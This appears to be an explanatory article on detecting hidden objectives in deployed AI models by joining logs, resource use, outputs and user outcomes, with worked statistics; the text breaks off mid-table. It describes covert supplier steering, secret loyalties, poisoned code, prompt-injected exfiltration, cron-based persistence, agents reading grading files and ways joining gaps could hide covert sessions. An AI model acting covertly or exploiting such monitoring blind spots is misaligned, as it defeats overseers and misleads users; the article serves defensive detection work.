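# Detecting hidden objectives in AI models by joining logs, resource use, outputs and user outcomes

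## What traces could a hidden objective leave, and where?

Companies that run AI models record the text the models produce, the tools they call, the computing power they use and, less often, what happens afterwards to the people the models advised. Engineers mostly use these records to find faults and calculate bills, but they might also help expose a model that is covertly pursuing an aim of its own. Any one kind of record may contain only a faint sign of such an aim, so the proposal is to join several kinds and look for signs that appear together.

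Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants comprehensive central records of all its critical AI development work, partly to make sure that no employee, attacker or AI model has manipulated the training of its models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (version of October 19, 2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward this state, which the company calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic plans to have AI search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The goal covers work inside the company but not customers' use of Claude. The public text, which Anthropic has partly redacted, gives no method for matching one record with another.

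### What counts as a hidden objective

A hidden objective is an aim that a model acts on but that its developers and users neither asked for nor know about. For example, an assistant that helps firms choose cloud services (rented computing and storage) might secretly aim to favour one supplier. It might act on this aim in 1 session in 1,000 and give honest advice in the rest, where a session is one customer's task from start to finish.

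An assistant whose objective is to win contracts for one supplier can search that supplier's documents for selling points, describe the supplier warmly, or leave a rival's discount out of the comparison. If one of these stops working, it can try another. Bugs, biases and misuse can produce very similar behaviour without the model having any such objective.

A bug can be rare, scattered and visible in several kinds of record, much as a hidden objective might be. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to servers meant for much longer inputs, a share that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Two more faults followed later that month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the company at first found users' complaints hard to tell from normal variation. In spring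 2026, three changes reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, and Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Unlike a hidden objective, though, a bug doesn't consistently benefit anyone. One of the 2025 faults, for example, put Thai characters into the middle of English answers.

Biases are harder to separate from hidden objectives, because they do have beneficiaries. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models of the time 17,014 coding prompts that called for some outside service. The models strongly favored Google and Amazon. When a user's code already relied on a particular service, the models replaced it with another provider's in 2% of cases without being asked. In a companion test with human participants, 87% did not directly notice the swap. This closely resembles the cloud example, but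 nothing in the study indicates that the models were working toward anyone's success. A skew in the training data could be enough to cause it. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, deliberately created such a skew by pairing one website more often with the better item in training examples, and the agents learned to prefer the website itself.

It is sometimes unclear whether a bias counts as a hidden objective. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) scores how much more gently a model treats bad news about its own maker than bad news about other companies, on a scale from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (total partiality). xAI's models scored 0.15. A company might have intended such a bias or might never have noticed it. If it was intended, it isn't a hidden objective in the strict sense, because the developer knows about it, but it may serve users just as badly.

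When a person misuses a model, the aim belongs to someone outside it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button can save a sentence in the assistant's long-term memory telling it to treat the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies. In their hypothetical example, a finance chief's assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier weeks after the executive clicked one of these buttons. The recommendation could be worded exactly like one from the covert assistant in the running example. But the planted sentence would be in that customer's saved memories, and customers who had never clicked would get ordinary advice.

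An outsider can also put an aim into the model itself during training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call the most serious version a secret loyalty, in which a model works for an attacker's interests across many situations. They distinguish it from a backdoor, where a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, and from a general ideological slant, which they think ordinary testing would catch fairly easily. A secret loyalty counts as a hidden objective under the definition above, regardless of who put it there, because the model has the aim and neither its developer nor its users know about it.

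### Four streams of records

A telemetry stream is one continuing kind of record about a deployed model. Four of them matter here.

| Stream | Typical fields | Possible sign in the cloud example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Tool calls with their inputs and results, documents retrieved, files opened, programs started | Extra searches for the favoured supplier; a rival's price list left unopened |
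| Resource use | Tokens read and written, processor time, network traffic | More tokens spent reading the favoured supplier's documents |
| Outputs | Answers, code, rankings, recommendations | More favourable mentions; code that assumes the favoured supplier |
| User outcomes | Spending, complaints, cancelled contracts, later failures | Higher bills months later, perhaps with no complaint |

Much of this already has standard names. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for software records. Its *Gen AI* list includes fields for the name, arguments and result of each tool call, the documents a model retrieved, and the full messages going in and out. It also has separate counts for input, output and reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a conversation identifier, which helps in matching records later. It has a field for an evaluator's score of an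 answer, but none for what the customer later spent. That information is usually in another system, such as billing or the support desk, and often at another company.

An agent's actions also leave traces in the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that monitors an AI agent from outside the agent's own software, recording the files it opens, the programs it starts and the network connections it makes, alongside its exchanges with the underlying model. These records are harder for an agent to avoid than an application's log, which covers only what passes through the application and can be bypassed with a single shell command.

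*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for nearly everything covered here except user outcomes, including the model's answers and token counts. In the table, the word has a narrower meaning that separates what a model did from what it wrote. A session's trace is the record of both.

User outcomes are the stream closest to the harm, but also the slowest and noisiest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives some idea of what they might contain. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick one book each. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books and hide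 that it was doing so, 40.7% chose one, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

Purchases would therefore have revealed the steering in this case, but complaints would have been a poor guide to it. Measuring whether people kept their chosen book would also have missed it. The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book to see whether they valued it enough to keep it. They had predicted that people who shopped through a chatbot would keep theirs more often, but the share who did so ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across all groups, with no statistically significant differences between them.

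### Why the signs can be faint, and when there are none

The covert cloud assistant mostly does things an honest assistant also does, such as reading suppliers' documents and recommending suppliers, sometimes warmly. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals found in a single message, in a whole transcript and across a population of transcripts. A model that pursues a hidden objective carefully might leave signals only at the population level.

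In a harmless example, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, and the habit became clear only across many answers and several model generations. It took both the answers and a record of users' settings to link the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere.

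We can reasonably expect a hidden objective to appear in more than one stream, because pursuing an aim takes steps and different systems record different steps. The cloud assistant reads (resource use), searches (activity logs) and recommends (outputs), and then the customer pays (user outcomes). Careful wording can make the recommendation look balanced, but it doesn't change the token count, which the model does not write. Zheng and colleagues describe a coding agent that is asked to tidy some code but reads a malicious web page and inserts a back door instead. The application's log might contain a successful "execute script" call, and the system's monitor might record a command shell writing to a file. Both entries look routine, and the problem is visible only when they are compared with the original request.

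However, a model that learned plenty about its favoured supplier in training doesn't have to read anything extra, so its resource use shows nothing unusual. An aim that works by omission, such as never mentioning a rival's discount, might leave even fewer signs.

A hidden objective that the model has not yet acted on leaves no sign anywhere. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable shift toward outputs that favour one party, occurring only when some private condition holds. The cloud assistant might, for instance, favour its supplier only in contracts above $50 million and never have handled one. Its logs, token counts, answers and customers' bills would then match those of an honest assistant, so joining them would reveal nothing. Real hidden objectives probably vary a lot in how often they affect behaviour.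 *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 test models with hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, like flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others, like loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in specific contexts.

Some hidden objectives fall between these extremes, affecting what the model does but staying within the ordinary range. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model, poisoned by a foreign intelligence service, that adds subtle security flaws only when it detects signs that the software is American. The rate of flaws stays within what people expect from AI-written code, and in their story nobody finds out for nine months. Joining records might help here, because the flaw rate could look normal overall and still differ between American and other software, but somebody would have to think of making that comparison.

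### How to measure a faint sign

Whether a measurement is odd depends on its baseline, which is how it behaves without a hidden objective. For AI recommendations, the baseline already includes preferences for some websites over others. Song and colleagues tested 12 agent models on shopping, hotel booking and searches for academic papers, comparing items that met the same requirements. Of 144 pairings of a model with a common website, 110 showed a statistically clear preference for or against the site. All 12 models preferred Walmart, and only two preferred Target. Preferences could also outweigh quality. When two items differed by one requirement and the agent picked only one of them, it typically picked the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed.

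Market share is also an unreliable baseline. Zhang and colleagues cite a report giving Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the code that their models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's services appeared more than 30% of the time and Microsoft's 2%. Anyone who expected suppliers to appear in proportion to their sales would suspect every model of a hidden objective against Microsoft. A better baseline for the cloud assistant would be the behaviour of a comparable model without the objective, on the same requests. There may be no such model, and if the assistant has had the objective since launch, its own history can't provide a clean baseline either.

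Suppose the firm running the assistant does have a good baseline. In each session, it counts the favourable mentions of the supplier and the tokens the assistant uses to read that supplier's documents. Both measures vary between sessions, and the standard deviation describes the typical size of that variation. An effect size is how far a hidden objective shifts a measure, in standard deviations. In the cloud example, both measures average 2 standard deviations above normal in the covert sessions. If ordinary sessions average 4 favourable mentions with a standard deviation of 1.5, covert sessions average 7.

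Although two standard deviations is a large effect by most standards, about 2.3% of ordinary sessions also exceed that level if ordinary variation follows a bell curve. This would be the false positive rate, the share of ordinary sessions flagged, of an alarm set there. The alarm's power, the probability of catching a covert session, would be about 50%, because the threshold sits at the covert sessions' average and roughly half of them fall below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more covert sessions but also flag more ordinary ones.

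The base rate, the share of all sessions that are covert, makes this much worse. Here it is 1 in 1,000, so a million sessions would include 1,000 covert ones, and the alarm would catch about 500 of them. It would also flag about 22,700 of the 999,000 innocent sessions. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are covert, is therefore about 2%, and an investigator would read about 46 flagged sessions for each covert one. Averaging over all sessions doesn't help either, because the covert ones are so few that they raise the overall average by only 0.002 standard deviations, an increase that a slightly longer product manual could also cause.

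The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. In the e-book experiment, people using the search page chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The p-value was 0.24, so if the search ranking had no influence, a gap at least that big would still turn up in about 24 experiments out of 100. This is weak evidence that the ranking affected choices, but it is also weak evidence that it didn't, because the search group had only roughly 400 people. If the true figure were 22.4%, a study of that size would get a p-value below the customary cutoff of 0.05 only about one time in five. Low statistical power is a common problem in studies of small effects, and when power is low, the lack of a significant result is not a good reason to think there is no effect.

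### Pattern, chance and cause

Anyone who examines joined records for a hidden objective has to determine whether there is a pattern, whether it is real, and whether it comes from an objective. Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the next.

Even noticing a pattern can be hard. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic knew that complaints were rising online but says it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could open.

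A pattern may still be due to chance or an error in the records. Suppose that in one month the cloud assistant's favourable mentions and reading tokens both rise for the same supplier. This would be some evidence against chance if an analyst had named that supplier and those two measures in advance. An analyst who tried 50 suppliers and dozens of measures would probably find some such coincidence anyway.

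Even a real pattern in a model's behaviour may not reveal its cause. OpenAI's goblins were a pattern well beyond chance, and they came from a training reward that happened to favour creature metaphors. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a subtler problem. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that its grader, the system that scores its work, rewards a particular way of writing loops in code, and the model starts writing loops that way. The same change in behaviour could have three explanations: the model may be trying to please the grader, it may have concluded that users also want such loops, or the training may simply have made that style more prominent.

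The cloud assistant's firm would face this problem too. For example, the supplier might have cut its prices and published longer manuals that month. An honest assistant would then recommend the supplier more often and use more tokens reading about it, so both measures would rise together without any hidden objective. Collecting more sessions would make the firm more certain that the rise was real, but wouldn't show why it happened.

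## How are separate records joined, and what is lost in the joining?

To check whether favourable mentions and reading tokens rise together, the cloud assistant's firm needs both numbers for the same session. The mentions are in the stored answers, the token counts are in a metering system, and another company may hold the customer's later bills. Joining puts these in a table with one row per session and one column per measurement.

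### From raw records to one row per session

The firm first collects the records, and it can lose information even at this stage. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In the cloud example, an entry for an opened document is of little use without the supplier's name.

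Each record needs a join key, an identifier or timestamp that also appears in other streams. The simplest key is a session number that every system copies into its own entries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that every tool call carry identifiers for the session and for the reasoning step that chose it, so that an analyst can find calls attributed to a step that never authorised them. The order of entries in a transcript is a poor substitute, because neighbouring entries may be barely related once work passes from one program to another.

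*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents an invented teaching case in which an agent emails documents for a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the gateway that delivers mail keep separate records. For one email, all three records show the same recipient and the same digital fingerprint of the attachment, so the firm can match them. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15.

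Those times are useful only if the clocks agree. If the gateway's clock ran five seconds slow, the delivery would seem to come before the approval, and a properly approved email would look like a violation. Aligning less frequent records takes more judgement. A monthly bill may cover dozens of sessions, and the firm has to decide how to divide it among them.

Finally, the firm reduces each session's records to one number per column, such as the count of favourable mentions. Total tokens rise with the length of a session, so the share of tokens spent on one supplier's documents is often a better measure. The firm also has to distinguish zeros from missing data. In the teaching case, one email has no approval in any surviving record, but a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues call this email undecidable, because the approval may have existed. Similarly,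 a blank in the complaints column might mean that the customer was satisfied or that the support system never received the session number.

Common formats make records easier to join. But *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that records with the same structure don't necessarily have the same meaning. For example, one system's count of input tokens might include retrieved documents while another's leaves them out.

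### Shared trace identifiers, and streams that lack them

Large websites already have a method for following one request through many programs. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the tracking number on a parcel. The first program gives the request a trace identifier, and each program passes it on to the next, usually in a message header. Every recorded operation, called a span, carries the trace identifier and a reference to the operation that started it, so the spans form a tree. The W3C Trace Context standard defines the identifier's format so that programs from different makers can pass it along.

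The tree breaks when a program passes on work without the identifier. For example, one program may put a task into a queue, and another may pick it up later with no record of which request it came from. The task still runs and the customer notices nothing, but the later steps appear to belong to no request. In July 2025, Dang and colleagues found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services at a large short-video platform. They built an AI system to repair the breaks, and after 112 days the share of monitored calls with a break in need of repair had fallen from 20.12% to 8.55%.

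A call recorded without a parent request doesn't prove that a link was broken, let alone that anything was concealed. The researchers inspected 1,088 such calls and found that 53.3% were work that no user request had caused or that engineers had detached on purpose. Only 15.6% were requests that had lost their identifier, and most of the rest came from mismatched settings.

If a stream has no shared identifier, software can sometimes rebuild a request's path from timestamps and from which programs exchanged messages. *Precise, Scalable and Online Request Tracing for Multi-tier Services of Black Boxes* (2010) tested this on a website with a web server, an application server and a database, and checked the results against tagged requests. The method reconstructed almost 100% of the paths correctly, and about 90% in the worst case after the researchers deleted 10% of the logs. An AI agent would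 probably be harder to follow, because it can take a different route each time it does the same task.

### What an agent reports and what the operating system records

An agent's trace contains the commands it issued, but not everything those commands did. If an agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the trace may contain a single command, with no mention of the keys or the destination. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents' system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, on 77 tasks that each agent attempted three times. Among the tasks where all three attempts passed the tests, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%.

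Unrelated activity can have a mundane reason. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Someone who saw only the network record might reasonably have suspected theft.

AgentSight, the outside monitor described in the previous section, joins the system's record to the agent's exchanges with its model. It reads the model's messages before encryption and after decryption, and it records events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Zheng and colleagues match an event to a message by three clues:

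- **Descent:** the program belongs to the family tree of programs that the agent started.
- **Timing:** the event comes within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response.
- **Content:** a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the event.

In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second AI model used them to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often AgentSight attaches an event to the wrong message.

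The first two clues fail when an agent's action takes effect after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, at an attacker's request, writes a script and tells cron, the computer's standard scheduler, to run it every hour. The agent then exits. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker's machine. The script's process isn't in the agent's family tree, and an hour is far outside a half-second window.

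AgentLoupe does this by giving each prompt a number and attaching that number to the programs, files and network connections the agent uses. When an agent sends a new prompt to its model, AgentLoupe marks the running program with the prompt's number, and any program it starts inherits the number. If a marked program writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the file, and any program that later opens or runs the file picks it up. In the cron test, the script got its number when the agent wrote it, so AgentLoupe could trace the later connection back to the original prompt.

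AgentLoupe's labels slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, while AgentSight's matching slowed the same tasks by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Bao and colleagues write that the labels' false-positive and false-negative rates "remain unquantified". Labels could spread too far, since a marked file would link every program that read it to the same prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording its connection to the old one.

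*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's messages. Its overhead is 0.2% to 3.5%. It also marks a parent program whenever a marked child program ends, even if no data passed between them. In systems like these, a mark indicates possible influence but doesn't prove that one event caused another.

Delayed actions also make it harder to keep one row per session. In another of Bao and colleagues' tests, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a guidance file for coding agents, and a later session read the file and carried out the instruction. A table of sessions would have the cause in one row and the effect in another. The firm could add a column listing the earlier sessions whose files each session had read, but most statistical tests assume that rows are independent, and these would no longer be.

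### Innocent mismatches

If the firm joins an agent's stated commands to the operating system's records and finds that they differ, the difference does not by itself show concealment, because software between the agent and the system can alter a command without the agent's involvement.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often commands are altered before they run in ordinary work. They replayed 47,828 shell calls (typed commands to the computer) that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had made on Windows for six developers at one company. The calls went through the same chain of software as before, except that the final program was replaced with one that reported what it received and executed nothing. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 of the 7,491 calls (12.0%) that carried code, escape sequences or long text. It merged some pairs of backslashes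 into single ones, which can change what a command means, and it cut off very long commands. In 80.7% of the cases where it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error.

The 12.0% figure applies only to these vulnerable calls, and it depends heavily on the setting. Across both agents, the software altered 1,199 calls, about 2.5% of all calls. On Linux, it altered none of Claude Code's calls. Two outside developers on Windows had much lower rates than the company's six, with changes in 5 of 605 vulnerable calls and 2 of 52.

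However, a session can contain hundreds of calls, so even a low rate of altered calls affects many sessions. At the company, 65 of the 261 sessions contained at least one altered call. If a hidden objective caused mismatches in 1 session in 1,000 and faulty software caused them in 1 in 4, an alarm for any mismatch would be nearly useless, because faulty software would set it off about 250 times as often.

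Automated judges can wrongly attribute failures to the model. Yang and colleagues had people label 102 failed calls, and the people traced 56 to the software in between. An AI judge that read the whole trace attributed 97 to the model. The trace contained the agent's original command and the error that came back, but not the altered command that caused the error. A firm could compare what each piece of software received, as the researchers did, and exclude known alterations before looking for suspicious ones.

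### Matching records by probability

Records of user outcomes often have no session number. If the cloud assistant recommends a database service and the customer orders it from the supplier a week later, the supplier's order record probably contains only a company name, a product and a date, so the firm has to estimate which session, if any, led to the order.

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method for joining records in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field that two records share, the method uses the probability m that the field agrees when the records belong together and the probability u that it agrees when they don't. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score, and a field that differs adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together.

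Here is a small example with invented probabilities.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Type of service | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.17 | −3.17 |
| Order within 14 days of session | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.00 | −2.25 |

If all three fields agree, the score is 17.06, which multiplies the odds of a true match by about 137,000. The final probability also depends on the starting odds, which may be very low. If the order could belong to any of 10,000 sessions and only one is right, the final odds are about 14 to 1, or a probability of 93%. If the company and service agree but the order came after two months, the score falls to 10.81 and the probability to about 15%.

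Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The firm would accept pairs above the upper one, reject pairs below the lower one and have a person examine those in between. They proved that this kind of rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any chosen error rates.

Adding up the weights assumes that, once we know whether a pair is a true match, the fields agree or differ independently. Repeat customers violate this assumption because the same company tends to ask about the same service. If a company had six sessions about databases in one fortnight, all six would score 17.06 for its next database order, and if the firm picked one at random, it would be right at most one time in six.

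### What wrong and missing links do to a correlation

A linkage error is either a record matched to the wrong session or a true match that the firm missed. Wrong matches usually hide a real pattern. If a wrong link pairs one session's mentions with a randomly chosen customer's bill, the two should be unrelated. *FlexRL* (2026) explains that, in regression, the slope among randomly mismatched pairs is zero.

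If a share w of the links is wrong at random, and the true correlation between mentions and bills is r, the correlation in the joined table is about (1 − w) × r. The correct links contribute (1 − w) of the original covariance, which measures how far the two move together, and the wrong links add none. The variation of each measure stays the same because the wrong links only reshuffle the values.

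If 20% of links are wrong, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.24. The number of sessions needed to detect a correlation grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, as the next section explains. If a share w of the links is wrong, the firm therefore needs about 1/(1 − w)² times as many sessions, which is 1.56 times as many for w = 20% and 4 times as many for w = 50%.

The losses multiply when the firm joins more streams. Suppose it matches both the token records and the bills to the stored answers, and each match is wrong for 20% of sessions, independently of the other. Both links are right for only 64% of sessions, so the correlation between tokens and bills shrinks to 64% of its true size, and the firm needs about 2.4 times as much data to detect it. Adding a badly linked third stream may be less useful than fixing the links between the first two.

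Joining errors affect individual sessions more directly. If the firm attaches 20% of token records to the wrong sessions, about 200 of the 1,000 covert sessions in the running example lose their raised token counts to other sessions, nearly all of which are not covert.

All this assumes that the errors are random. In simulations, *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) made the chance of a wrong link depend on some of the same variables as the outcome. Simpler corrections that ignored this overlap still gave biased estimates of some effects. The same problem could easily arise with agents. Long sessions that start many background jobs probably lose more identifiers and use more tokens, so the errors would be concentrated in sessions with unusual resource use.

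A model could also cause joining errors, intentionally or not, by acting through scheduled jobs or queues that drop the identifier. The firm might then measure a reassuring overall error rate of 2% even if the rate for covert sessions were 60%. We know of no direct way to measure the rate for covert sessions without already knowing which sessions are covert, but the firm could estimate it by planting artificial covert sessions.

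*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that missed links leave fewer records to analyse, which reduces statistical power, and can also make the remaining records unrepresentative. A stricter threshold in the Fellegi-Sunter method generally produces fewer wrong links but more missed ones.

### Late outcomes and deleted records

Some outcomes are missing because they haven't happened yet. If the firm compares January's sessions with March's at the end of March, January's customers have had longer to run up bills or complain. The firm can make the comparison fairer by giving every session the same follow-up period, say 90 days, and leaving out sessions too recent to have completed it. But it then learns nothing from outcome data until three months after the assistant starts steering customers.

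Other outcomes are never recorded, often for reasons connected with the harm. Suppose the assistant steers 100 customers, and the bills of 50 rise by 20% while the other 50 see no change. The average increase is 10%. If half of the customers with higher bills leave before the 90 days end, the firm has bills for only 75 customers, and their average increase is 6.7%. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) uses the term "sampling bias" for the difference between the effect among linked cases and the effect among all cases, and treats it separately from the dilution that false links cause. Better matching can't recover bills that don't exist, but the firm can count the departures as an outcome.

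Privacy rules can remove the prompts and outputs that other records would be joined to. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers whose data it had previously not retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, and argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's roadmap, the company had reviewed the question in an internal report in March and decided in May not to set a further public goal with a deadline.

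Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in early September that the company was backing away from it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which stores the monitoring data in cloud accounts that customers control. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings directly to the customer. Until this is ready, eligible customers get zero retention and others remain under the 30-day rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is instead testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

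These systems target misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials. A search for hidden objectives would need conversations to be kept longer, because text deleted after 30 days can't be joined to a bill that arrives after 90. A firm could instead compute each session's row before deleting the text, keeping the number of favourable mentions but not the answers themselves. It could then analyse only the measurements it had thought of in advance. If an analyst later suspected that the assistant was leaving out rivals' discounts, the answers needed to check this would be gone.

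Patterns could also be missed when customers control the storage. The covert assistant's 1,000 sessions might be spread across hundreds of customers, with only a few in each account. Each customer's reviewers would see warnings only about their own traffic, so none of them might see a pattern that is clear across all customers.

There are good reasons for these limits, however. Stable identifiers make joining accurate, but Jarmak points out that they can also reveal sensitive relationships between users, agents and actions, and that a central store of traces gives a lot of power to whoever can search it.

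### Altered and incomplete records

Joined records are only as trustworthy as the systems that wrote them. A digital signature, a code computed from a text with a secret key, lets a reader check that nobody has changed the text since the key's holder signed it. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, the text going into and out of its models within the company. It started doing this while building a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of model weights. By October 19, 2026, the signatures had revealed one integrity fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

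A valid signature doesn't show that a log is complete. In Zhao and colleagues' teaching case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. That log's chain of cryptographic fingerprints detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

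The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for some products. But as Zhao and colleagues note, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. They recommend that a second system, outside the agent's control, record every important kind of action, and that operators routinely compare the two systems' records. The cloud assistant's firm already has two such independent records, its metering data and the supplier's bills, because the assistant writes neither.

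## How much does combining faint signals help?

Once the firm has one row per session, it can calculate how many sessions it needs to detect the covert assistant, and how far that number falls when it combines several measurements. The calculations below assume perfect links between records. They use a false positive rate of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05, because running many tests at 0.05 would produce many false alarms.

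### How many sessions one stream needs

Suppose the firm averages the favourable mentions over n sessions and compares the result with the baseline. A hidden objective raises this average by d, measured in standard deviations of a single session. If the sessions are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n in the same units. Dividing the average's excess over the baseline by this standard deviation gives a z-score, which averages 0 for an honest assistant and d√n for one with the hidden objective.

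An honest assistant's z-score exceeds 3.09 only once in 1,000 tests, so the firm sets its alarm there. For 80% power, a covert assistant's z-score has to average 0.84 more than that, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d√n must equal z_alpha + z_beta = 3.09 + 0.84, which gives

n ≈ (z_alpha + z_beta)² / d² ≈ 15.5 / d².

In the running example, 1 session in 1,000 is covert and has a shift of 2 standard deviations, so d is 0.002 and the firm needs about 3.9 million sessions. Because n depends on the inverse square of d, the firm would need 100 times as many sessions, or about 390 million, if only 1 in 10,000 were covert.

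The same formula shows what a clean result can rule out. With a million sessions, the test has 80% power only if at least 1 session in about 500 is covert, or about 2,000 sessions in total. The firm could easily find nothing even if the assistant were steering 1,000 customers.

### Adding up several streams

Now suppose the firm has four streams but so few sessions that each stream's z-score averages only 1 when the assistant is covert. One stream alone would set off the alarm about 2% of the time. If the firm adds the four z-scores, the total averages 4. If the streams vary independently, their noise partly cancels, and the total's standard deviation is only 2. Dividing the total by 2 gives a combined z-score that averages 2, which would set off the alarm 14% of the time.

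This is Stouffer's method, which adds k z-scores and divides by √k. The method first appeared in a footnote, according to the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007). A 14% chance of detection is seven times as high as 2%, but the firm would still usually miss the assistant. The firm would need 16 such streams to reach 80%.

Streams from the same sessions are unlikely to be independent, because long sessions tend to have more tokens, tool calls and mentions of every supplier. If the noise in each pair of streams has a correlation of 0.5, the total's standard deviation is 3.16 instead of 2, the combined z-score averages 1.26, and the power is only 3%. Adding more streams of this kind can never raise the power above 5%. If the firm overlooks the correlation and still divides the total by 2, an honest assistant will set off the alarm 2.5% of the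 time, 25 times the intended rate.

Noise that signals share can also be useful. Suppose session length correlates at 0.8 with the tokens spent on the supplier's documents, and the hidden objective doesn't affect session length. The firm can then subtract the part of the token count that session length predicts. This removes 64% of the ordinary variance, so a test of the average token count needs only 36% as many sessions, or 1.4 million instead of 3.9 million.

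Adding streams that carry no signal makes detection less likely. If one stream's z-score averages 2 and three others average 0, a test of the first stream alone has 14% power, but a test of the sum of all four has 2%. The firm can give more weight to streams where it expects larger shifts, though it may not know which those are.

### Fisher's method and likelihood ratios

Fisher's method combines p-values instead of z-scores. It adds up −2 ln(p) over the k streams and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, the distribution that the total follows if the streams are independent and there is no effect. A very small p-value adds a great deal to this total, so one striking stream can carry the others. In these two invented cases, each method passes the 0.001 threshold once:

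| z-scores of the four streams | Stouffer's combined p | Fisher's combined p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
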